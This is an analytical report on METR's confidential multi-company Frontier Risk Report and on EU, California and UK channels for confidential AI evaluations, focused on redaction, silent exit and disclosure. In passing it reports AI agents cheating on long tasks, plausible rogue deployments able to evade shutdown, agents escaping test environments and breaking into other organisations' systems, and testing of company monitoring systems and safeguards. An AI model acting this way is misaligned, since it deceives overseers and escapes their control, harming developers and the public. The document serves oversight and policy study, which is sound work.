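WHO's advisers on the origin of COVID-19 told readers what information they had requested but not received. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, got far more information from the companies it assessed. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their best internal models and gave it unpublished information about how they used AI. In return, METR accepted conditions that make it hard for outsiders to know what its public report leaves out. It described these conditions openly, so an assessment body can learn from them.

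### How the pilot worked

In a progress report of November 2025, METR (2025) set out a plan to assess regularly whether the AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of people losing control of AI. It would work with companies individually and combine the results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was the first attempt. It came out on 19 May and covers the month from 16 February to 16 March. METR and the companies went through five steps:

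1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models. This included the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem and before it answers.
2. Each company supplied unpublished information about what these models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
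4. Each company decided which of its unpublished information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report. A week before the planned publication date, it sent the companies a draft for information and not for approval, and then made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have protected it against a determined effort to shut it down.

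The pilot assessed companies at a particular time, whereas most earlier evaluations assessed a single model around its release. This suits the risk because a developer's staff may use a model for months before the public can. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which thanks donors for their support, calls the pilot the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far, but the Frontier Risk Report itself says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Both can be accurate, since an assessor can study the evidence thoroughly and still leave the public unable to check the work.

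### What each form of access adds

Anyone with an account can test a public model, but only the developer can provide an unreleased one. A model's raw reasoning helps an assessor interpret its scores. METR found that agents had cheated in some runs of long tasks that would have appeared as successes in a table of results. The reasoning is not always reliable either, and METR ran experiments on how misleading it can be.

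Companies can provide information that no outside test can, such as how they monitor their own agents, but this information is harder to verify. METR's evidence included the companies' statement that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. An outsider would need the training records to confirm that. METR also used incidents that companies reported to it privately, but a company can report only the incidents it has noticed and is willing to share.

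An Anthropic employee initiated a separate project in which a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company testing the systems it uses to monitor its agents. METR included the findings in the Frontier Risk Report. Because of this testing, METR probably knew more about the weaknesses of Anthropic's monitoring than about those of the other three companies. Comparing the companies by the number of flaws METR found would have penalised Anthropic for allowing the closest testing.

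Companies will share such material only with an assessor they trust to protect it. METR (2026) assigns information to six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. These measures would be useful to the UN panel on AI, whose founding resolution has no rules for confidential files. They do not remove every risk, and in August METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

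### The conditions METR accepted

The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier agreements that had required METR to submit some evaluation reports for approval. A company could no longer stop METR from publishing an unwelcome conclusion about the industry, but it could still withhold the facts about itself that supported the conclusion.

Companies could remove or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves. METR disclosed these changes only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. It also had "a relatively high bar" for contesting a redaction. The companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report does not mark these cuts.

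In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". A careful editor would cut such a claim from any report, and doing so creates a bias only if METR kept favourable claims that were equally weak. But METR also says that its need for good relations with the companies affected judgements of this kind. An assessor that depends on being invited back has a reason to treat unflattering claims more strictly than favourable ones, perhaps without noticing.

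METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. This protected the most open company and may have made it easier for rivals to take part. But while readers learn that agents somewhere in the industry could start a rogue deployment, they can't tell which company is least able to stop one. A government deciding where to send inspectors, or a business choosing a supplier, needs that information. METR's private reports could presumably have supported some comparison, at least for the tests it ran on every company's model.

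### What the redaction statement assures

The Frontier Risk Report opens with a redaction statement, in which METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This is stronger than the assurance US intelligence agencies gave about their classified annex on COVID-19, because the agencies had removed the material themselves, while METR had seen the full text and was judging cuts made by the companies.

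The statement covers only information that METR received, so METR could give it in good faith even if a company had never mentioned its most worrying tests. It also covers only whether the removed information matters to METR's own conclusions, which concern rogue deployments. A removed passage about another danger might matter a great deal to a regulator without affecting those conclusions. A company might also remove five details, none of which would change the conclusion alone, even though a reader who saw all five would be less confident in it.

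METR could reduce the last problem by publishing a short description of each cut and the reason for it. Readers could then also distinguish a report with a few colourful examples removed from one with no cuts. Under the pilot's rules, both would carry the same statement.

### What silent exit does to the sample

Any company could leave the pilot without METR telling the public, until the company approved the use of its unpublished information. That approval came after METR had prepared its private reports, so a company could have read METR's assessment of it before deciding whether to stay.

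An invented example shows how this can distort the result. Suppose 1,000 companies start an assessment and 30 per cent have a serious problem. Half of those with a problem leave, perhaps because they dislike what the assessor found. Of the companies without a problem, 5 per cent leave for harmless reasons, such as a lawyer's worry about leaks.

| | Start | Leave | Remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problem | 300 | 150 | 150 |
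| No serious problem | 700 | 35 | 665 |
| Total | 1,000 | 185 | 815 |
| Share with a serious problem | 30% | 81% | 18% |

If exits are not disclosed, the public sees only the 815 companies that remain. About 18 per cent of them have a serious problem, so the industry looks much safer than it is, even though the assessor judged every company correctly. Disclosing exits would let readers infer that any company that left probably has a serious problem, because 150 of the 185 (81 per cent) do.

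The 81 per cent figure depends heavily on how often companies leave for harmless reasons. If 30 per cent of the sound companies left instead of 5 per cent, only about 42 per cent of those leaving would have a serious problem. Nobody knows the real rates for AI developers, and four companies are far too few to estimate them. Under the pilot's rules, the list of four participants also does not show whether any other company started.

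#### When silence gives a company away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed why silence may not protect a company with bad news. Suppose four companies have safety scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20. Everyone knows that each company has a score, and a company can publish its score or stay silent but cannot lie. If all four stay silent, readers assume that each has the average score, 50. The companies with 80 and 60 therefore gain by publishing. Readers then assume an average of 30 for the remaining two, so the company with 40 publishes as well. Only the company with 20 stays silent, and readers can infer that it has the lowest score.

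This argument applies only if readers know that a developer missing from the report has something to disclose. They would then assume the worst about that developer, and silent exit would do little harm. In 1985 another economist, Ronald Dye, showed that a company can hide bad news if outsiders cannot tell whether it has any evidence.

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a quarter of companies have never taken the test, and readers cannot tell an untested company from a tested one that stays silent. In Dye's model, tested companies that score below about 33 then stay silent. They make up another quarter of all companies, so half of the silent companies are hiding a score, and those scores average about 17. The other half are untested and, if they are typical, would average 50. A reader's best guess for a silent company is therefore about 33, so a company that scored 25 is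 better off saying nothing.

If a developer leaves silently, outsiders cannot tell whether it left after reading its private report, declined at the start, or was never invited. METR warns staff in its confidentiality policy that confirming they do *not* have access to something can reveal information by exclusion. This caution makes sense when the secret is an unreleased model, but it also prevents staff from clarifying who took part.

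#### The case for allowing it

The argument for silent exit is that companies might otherwise refuse to join. A developer could reasonably want a way out of an untried process, and assessing four willing companies is more informative than assessing none. METR says it offered the option partly because it wanted to keep good relations with companies. It is unclear whether any of the four would have refused without that option.

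But the option to leave also gives companies leverage. A company that threatens to leave may get a redaction it would otherwise have been refused, and outsiders would never hear of the threat.

An earlier deadline for leaving silently would keep much of the benefit. A company could leave without any record until the assessor starts testing its model. After that, the report would record any exit, along with the company's reason if it wished to give one. The EU's pesticide rules similarly require companies to give notice of a study before there are any results. Publishing only the number of exits would be less effective, because so few companies develop the most advanced models that readers would quickly guess the names.

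### Reviews of one company at a time

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models pose a low risk. For the first review, in October 2025, METR read the unredacted report and an internal Anthropic critique of it, sent written questions and interviewed key employees. In a March 2026 review, METR (2026) again worked from the unredacted report and summarized for readers what Anthropic had redacted.

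A review of this kind starts from the company's argument, whereas METR chose the questions in the Frontier Risk Report. Starting from the argument lets the reviewer test one chain of reasoning closely. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of its models automating research was very low. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the claim, because its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it. An assessor who had only Anthropic's evidence could not have judged whether the claim was right.

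METR published the original review alongside a second version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions rely on unpublished evidence. The International AI Safety Report would be easier to check if its writers did the same beside each claim that relies on a company's document.

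The terms vary a great deal between projects, even for the same assessor. METR took part in four more arrangements later in 2026. It joined Redwood Research in testing OpenAI's system for monitoring agents, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave a fairly brief opinion on that one section. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A METR team also began working inside Anthropic in October.

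| Project | Access | The company's power over the text | What METR could tell readers about cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models, raw reasoning, unpublished information | Could cut or anonymise facts about itself, or leave | Whether the cuts mattered to the conclusions |
| OpenAI monitoring test, July–August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | Could cut sensitive information from a broad summary | Nothing independently |
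| Anthropic misalignment review, October | The company's internal risk report only | Could veto the review or cut any part of it | That Anthropic made no cuts |
| Anthropic research assessment, November | Information about training and computing power, results of unreleased models, interviews | Could cut unpublished information | That Anthropic cut most of the best evidence |
| Team inside Anthropic, from October | Office, company hardware, internal systems | Could require cuts in narrow categories | That METR disputes a cut |

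Giving assessors more access did not make the published results more open. OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring system, but the public summary included no independent account of the redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues had the least access and the weakest formal rights, yet Anthropic removed nothing from their text. Their review was based on a single document, so it may have contained little that the company wanted to keep confidential.

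#### A conclusion without most of its evidence

The November assessment is the hardest test so far of whether a redaction statement is enough. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the company's use of AI, also with great uncertainty.

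Anthropic then removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers this and did so. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Even so, Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR acknowledges the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence. Other experts, who cannot see it, might have interpreted it differently.

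Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would harm the company commercially and show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because faster development elsewhere could increase the danger METR was assessing. But a company protecting its lead would want the same cuts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the redaction was needed for safety.

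The public still learned something new from METR's access. Anthropic had published an acceleration of 1.7 times in the documentation for one of its models. METR used the company's index of test scores and got 1.9 times, because it could include results from models that Anthropic had not yet released. In staff polls, employees claimed to work up to 12 times faster, but METR dismissed these polls as very weak evidence.

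Anthropic's right to make cuts also did not prevent METR from criticising the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But Anthropic had denied that those models had crossed its early warning threshold, and METR thought it plausible that they already had. The assessment also shows that METR will publish a damaging redaction statement when it has grounds to, which makes its more reassuring statement in May easier to believe.

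In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, objects to relying on an evaluator's private judgement at all. She argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control. A financial auditor who keeps a client's records secret still applies published accounting rules, but an AI evaluator has no such rules, so readers need to see more of the evidence to judge the reasoning. I find this convincing, and it applies equally to an international assessment body that reads confidential files.

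### Money, free access and a shortage of evaluators

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access and tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell model use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute among METR's donors. In August METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. In November 2025 it had sought around $5 million for each of its main areas of work.

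This money makes METR less dependent on the companies, but METR still needs them for access to their internal models. A developer that disliked a report could end that access, and no law would let METR challenge the decision. METR's donors, like the UN panel's, may also hope for a particular conclusion.

The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix with money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, who founded METR in 2022 after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers. METR also reviewed the Hugging Face incident, for which the UN panel had no records of its own. An international body that cites METR on several subjects is relying on one organisation's judgement, and should not present the citations as independent confirmation.

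### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

Anthropic and OpenAI offered less in negotiations than they had pledged, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. The companies worried that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, and they discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator based at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that the description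 did not fit all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR and Redwood had been unable to disclose this independently after their test at OpenAI that summer.

A ban on working for two companies at once would protect secrets, but it would make an exercise like the Frontier Risk Report harder to organise. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR already keeps the embedded team's material from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. If the same barrier applies to an industry-wide report, the report may have to omit METR's best evidence.

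Anthropic's arrangement with METR became public on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what a company and its evaluators understand about its systems. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. METR promised to describe the limits of its access in its report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

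Other evaluators get less. Anthropic plans three tiers of access:

- **Narrow investigations**, which evaluators need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in this tier.
- **Broader information**, with publication subject only to redactions that the evaluator may publicly dispute.
- **Employee-like access**, with similar publication rights. METR has this tier.

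Evaluators can gain more independence from the company as it gets to know them. This is an understandable way to build trust, but it means a new evaluator has to please the company to get that independence.

Anthropic's first embedded partner was Faculty, a commercial firm owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies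 they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard. METR comes much closer because it accepts free access but no fees.

Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them. OpenAI had not yet presented a plan for embedded evaluators when Tom's Hardware reported on Anthropic's in October. METR's October and November reports on the two companies came from earlier agreements, so they do not show how the new publication rights work when the two sides disagree.

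### The planned repeat

METR wrote in May that it tentatively planned a similar exercise with several companies in late 2026. Its Updates page listed no second Frontier Risk Report on 23 November, but that page omits the first one too, so this is only weak evidence that none has been published. METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), but these cover public models and did not require access to companies' internal systems.

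Readers of a second report would notice if Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI were missing, because they know all four took part in the first. But they could not tell whether the missing company had declined to join or had left after reading METR's findings.

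## Government channels for confidential AI evaluations: the EU, California and the United Kingdom

METR could study four companies' internal models because the companies agreed, and any of them could have withdrawn. Governments now collect similar material, some by law and some by agreement. An international assessment body can't compel developers to answer its questions, so it matters whether these governments may share what they receive with it.

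| Channel | What the developer provides | Who receives it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model report | Its risk assessment of a model, with test results | AI Office, part of the European Commission | A summary, in some cases |
| EU information request | Documents and answers | The Commission, and sometimes up to three scientific advisers | Nothing by right |
| California internal-use summary | A summary of its own assessment of catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing by right |
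| California incident report | An account of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual reports from 2027 |
| UK testing | Access to models, often before release | AI Security Institute | Whatever the institute publishes |

None of these channels gives an international assessment body a right to the material.

### What developers report to the EU

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to a guide to the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

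Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out the code's safety and security commitments. Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, therefore helped decide what developers should report to the EU, but this does not entitle him to read the reports.

According to the law firm BCLP, a company that signs the code must give the AI Office a model report before putting a model on the market. The report describes the risks the company identified, how it analysed them and what it did about them. Under the code, the company should also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can see what the model did as well as how it scored.

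Five samples would catch some faults but miss many. If a software crash spoiled one run in 20, five random samples would all look normal about 77 per cent of the time. The AI Office would have to ask for the full transcripts to be reasonably sure of finding the problem.

Signatories publish a summary of a model report only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. An international assessor could cite the summary but would know less about the tests than the AI Office does.

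Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. It must still obey the Act and can prove compliance in another way, but the AI Office may then receive the evidence in a form that is harder to compare with other companies' reports.

### The power to demand more

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *Article 91*, the European Commission's page with the text of the law, the Commission may request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The developer must supply this by a set deadline. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

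The Commission can also test a model itself when a developer's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or when the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 92*). It can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to run the tests. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), the German trade publication etailment's summary of a Heise report. Developers would find it harder to select the tests run there than the tests they run themselves.

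In serious cases the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the powers as a sequence that starts with requests for information. That order is sensible for a regulator that still has to learn how each company works, but it could delay an evaluation until months after a model's release.

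The Commission may demand information to check compliance or to help its own scientific advisers do their work. It could not, for example, demand information from OpenAI merely because the UN panel on AI wanted it for its annual report.

### Why the EU cannot simply pass the files on

The European Commission's *Recital 167* summarises the AI Act's duty of confidentiality, under which everyone involved in applying the law should protect trade secrets, confidential business information, and public and national security. Article 78 makes this duty binding.

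As an exception, the same article allows the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate secrecy. A British or Canadian regulator could qualify. The exception does not appear to cover the UN panel on AI, because the panel is not a regulator and does not belong to any single country.

A developer could still consent to disclosure, since much of the secrecy exists for its benefit. An assessor might ask the developer to let the AI Office share one section of a model report. That would be quicker than changing the law, but the developer could refuse, as it can when the assessor asks it for the information directly.

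### The EU's scientific panel and its alerts

The EU has its own scientific panel to advise the AI Office. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues found no such declarations in the UN panel's first report.

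At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or a few closely associated countries, and each of those countries gets at least one seat if it has a suitable applicant. Before the appointments, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, argued in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that these quotas could exclude better-qualified people. Zenner wanted experts from outside the developers who had tested advanced models. But such testers often work under contracts with developers, so the independence rule could exclude some of the most experienced candidates.

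The panel can obtain confidential evidence, but only through the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission appoints a rapporteur, who leads a task, and may appoint two other members as contributors.
2. The rapporteur asks for information, with the support of at least a third of the panel, and explains why the task is impossible without it.
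3. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request whether the demand is necessary and proportionate.
4. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission can send the developer a formal request.
5. The rapporteur promises to use the answer only for the stated purpose and describes how the group will protect it.
6. The rapporteur and contributors can then read the material for a limited time through a secure system.

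The UN panel on AI could copy much of this, particularly the time limit and the written promise. But the EU panel's independence is limited, because the Commission chooses the rapporteur, judges the request and controls access to the answer.

The panel's strongest tool is the **qualified alert**, a formal warning to the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Members can start one on their own initiative, but a simple majority must approve it. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to act on it or close it, and can pause this period by asking for more information.

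Secrecy could make it hard for the panel to agree on an alert. A majority of its 60 members is 31, but at most three may have read the developer's confidential files. At least 28 of those voting for the alert would have to rely on their colleagues' account. The three could describe the files in general terms, but the regulation does not specify how much they may reveal to the rest of the panel.

The public may not learn about an alert either. The regulation requires the panel's opinions and recommendations to be published on a website, except where this would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". It does not include alerts among the documents to be published, or require the AI Office to announce that it has closed one. The exception for strategic interests is broad enough to cover embarrassing findings about a European developer, although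 nothing suggests that the Commission has used it that way.

### The first requests and what followed

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. 24 August seems more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents AI providers.

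The Commission did not name the recipients of its safety questions, which covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent another set of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. By November the largest developers had answered the safety questions, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, and the AI Office was analysing the replies.

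The office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. The companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) dates the questions to the Friday before 9 November, but Bloomberg's sources place them in October. The scientific panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

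Asking for every case was a good decision, because companies choose which examples to publicise. But Virkkunen told ECO that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. She said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press.

For example, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic checked more than 140,000 evaluation runs after OpenAI's incident and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Before that search, Anthropic could not have told the Commission about these three runs, even if it had honestly reported everything it knew.

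How far the AI Act applies to such tests is also unclear. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so legal experts doubt that it covers the escapes, Hardwareluxx reports. A Commission official took the view that it does apply when a model breaks out and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the EU has weaker powers over internal testing, where some of the most worrying evidence arises.

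Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, though it might delay the decision until January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission's account of the scientific panel's November meeting does not mention a qualified alert.

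### California: reports on internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a **summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use** of their models. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

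The Office of Emergency Services receives the company's summary of its own work, not the test records. The office may limit access to staff with a specific need to see the summary, which is exempt from the state's public records law. The annual public reports do not have to cover the summaries, so an international assessor may never learn what a summary contained.

**Incident reports** cover a wider group of developers, because the revenue threshold does not apply. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state may pass these reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The list does not include foreign governments or international bodies.

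The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so it is debatable whether the company had to report the attack to California.

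From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. With so few large developers, even a simple count may identify a company, just as totals exposed small groups of CFC producers. The state could avoid this by publishing very little detail, but an international body would then learn only that some incidents had happened.

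SB 53 is stricter about redactions in the documents developers must publish, such as their safety frameworks. A developer may remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but it must keep the full text for five years and, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, describe what kind of information it removed and why. METR's Frontier Risk Report told readers less about its redactions, since it did not mark every cut. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for such large companies.

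A developer can prepare for California's SB 53 and the EU code together. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both. Similar documents would make it easier for an assessor to compare what each government asked for, but would not make it easier to compare the companies' confidential answers.

Illinois has added an audit requirement in SB 315. An auditor can check a company's statements against its records, which a reader of a quarterly summary cannot do. The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary commitment, so a developer could ignore it without breaking the law.

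### The UK institute: access by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute tests how capable AI models are and how well their safeguards resist attack. Developers give it access by agreement, often before release, as it has no legal power to demand it. They have a practical reason to cooperate, because they can fix problems before the public uses the model.

The institute has published some results about named models. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and both published the findings. Readers could later repeat some of the tests on the public versions, although a developer may change a model between testing and release.

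The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 instead summarised two years of tests on more than 30 models without naming the models behind the results. The share of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks that models completed rose from about 10 per cent in early 2024 to about 50 per cent. The institute also found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. It needed about ten minutes to find a general method of getting one model to answer questions about biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

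These findings are valuable because an independent tester with privileged access produced them. The International AI Safety Report had to take many of its comparable findings from developers' documents. A government can also learn from these findings that safeguards are improving but still fail, without knowing which company did best.

Readers can check little of it. They can compare the general trend with public benchmarks, and the institute has released its testing software, so other researchers can build similar tests. But outsiders don't have the private tasks or the full transcripts. Without the models' names, they also can't repeat the seven-hour attack on the same system or tell whether the slower result came from one unusually careful developer.

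Anonymity also hides changes in the sample, as unannounced withdrawals could in METR's pilot. If a developer with weak safeguards stopped giving the institute access, the average would improve even if no model had become safer. The institute could reduce this problem by stating how many leading developers took part each year and whether any had refused.

The institute would probably need the developers' permission to share unpublished results, even with the International AI Safety Report, most of whose secretariat works there. An informal hint from a colleague would be worse than no information, because reviewers could not assess it.

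### What the institutes share with one another

Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

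The members have run joint tests, starting with Meta's Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download. They have since tested models in several languages and examined agents that use software tools. The tests showed that small differences in method change a score, which matters when combining results from several countries. None of the tests required a member to share a developer's confidential files.

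Sharing methods is easier than sharing results because it doesn't require a developer's permission. A British tester can explain how to run a cyber test without revealing how an unreleased model performed. An international assessment body could use the network's agreed methods and ask each institute whether its unpublished results support a particular finding. But the institutes have no duty to answer, and three confirmations may amount to only one result if all three institutes tested the same model with the same method.

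In September 2026 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe would work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on model evaluation, according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). This statement of intent does not show that the partners exchange confidential results.

### Compulsion against cooperation

The best argument for compulsion is that it prevents companies from quietly declining to take part. The EU can ask every large developer the same questions and fine those that give misleading answers. Under the voluntary British system, an uncooperative company can keep its information private while a more open one risks bad publicity, so companies have less reason to take part if they have more to hide.

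A legal duty to answer does not guarantee fuller answers, however. A regulator has to specify what it wants, and a developer's lawyers can limit their answer to that. Staff may also speak less freely when the Commission could use their words in a case against their employer. An engineer helping British testers before a release has more reason to mention an odd result that nobody asked about.

The evidence so far doesn't show whether legal powers or voluntary cooperation works better. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). They did so just before the enforcement powers began, so they may have feared a fine, but they may also have wanted a good relationship with a new regulator.

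When a government compels companies to provide evidence, that evidence also becomes more closely tied to that government. Most leading developers are American, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. If the US government saw EU requests as a way to obtain industrial secrets, it might discourage companies from answering fully. It would probably object more strongly if the Commission forwarded the answers to a UN body with Chinese and Russian members. A voluntary agreement with a company avoids some of this conflict, although the developer's home government can still object on national security grounds.

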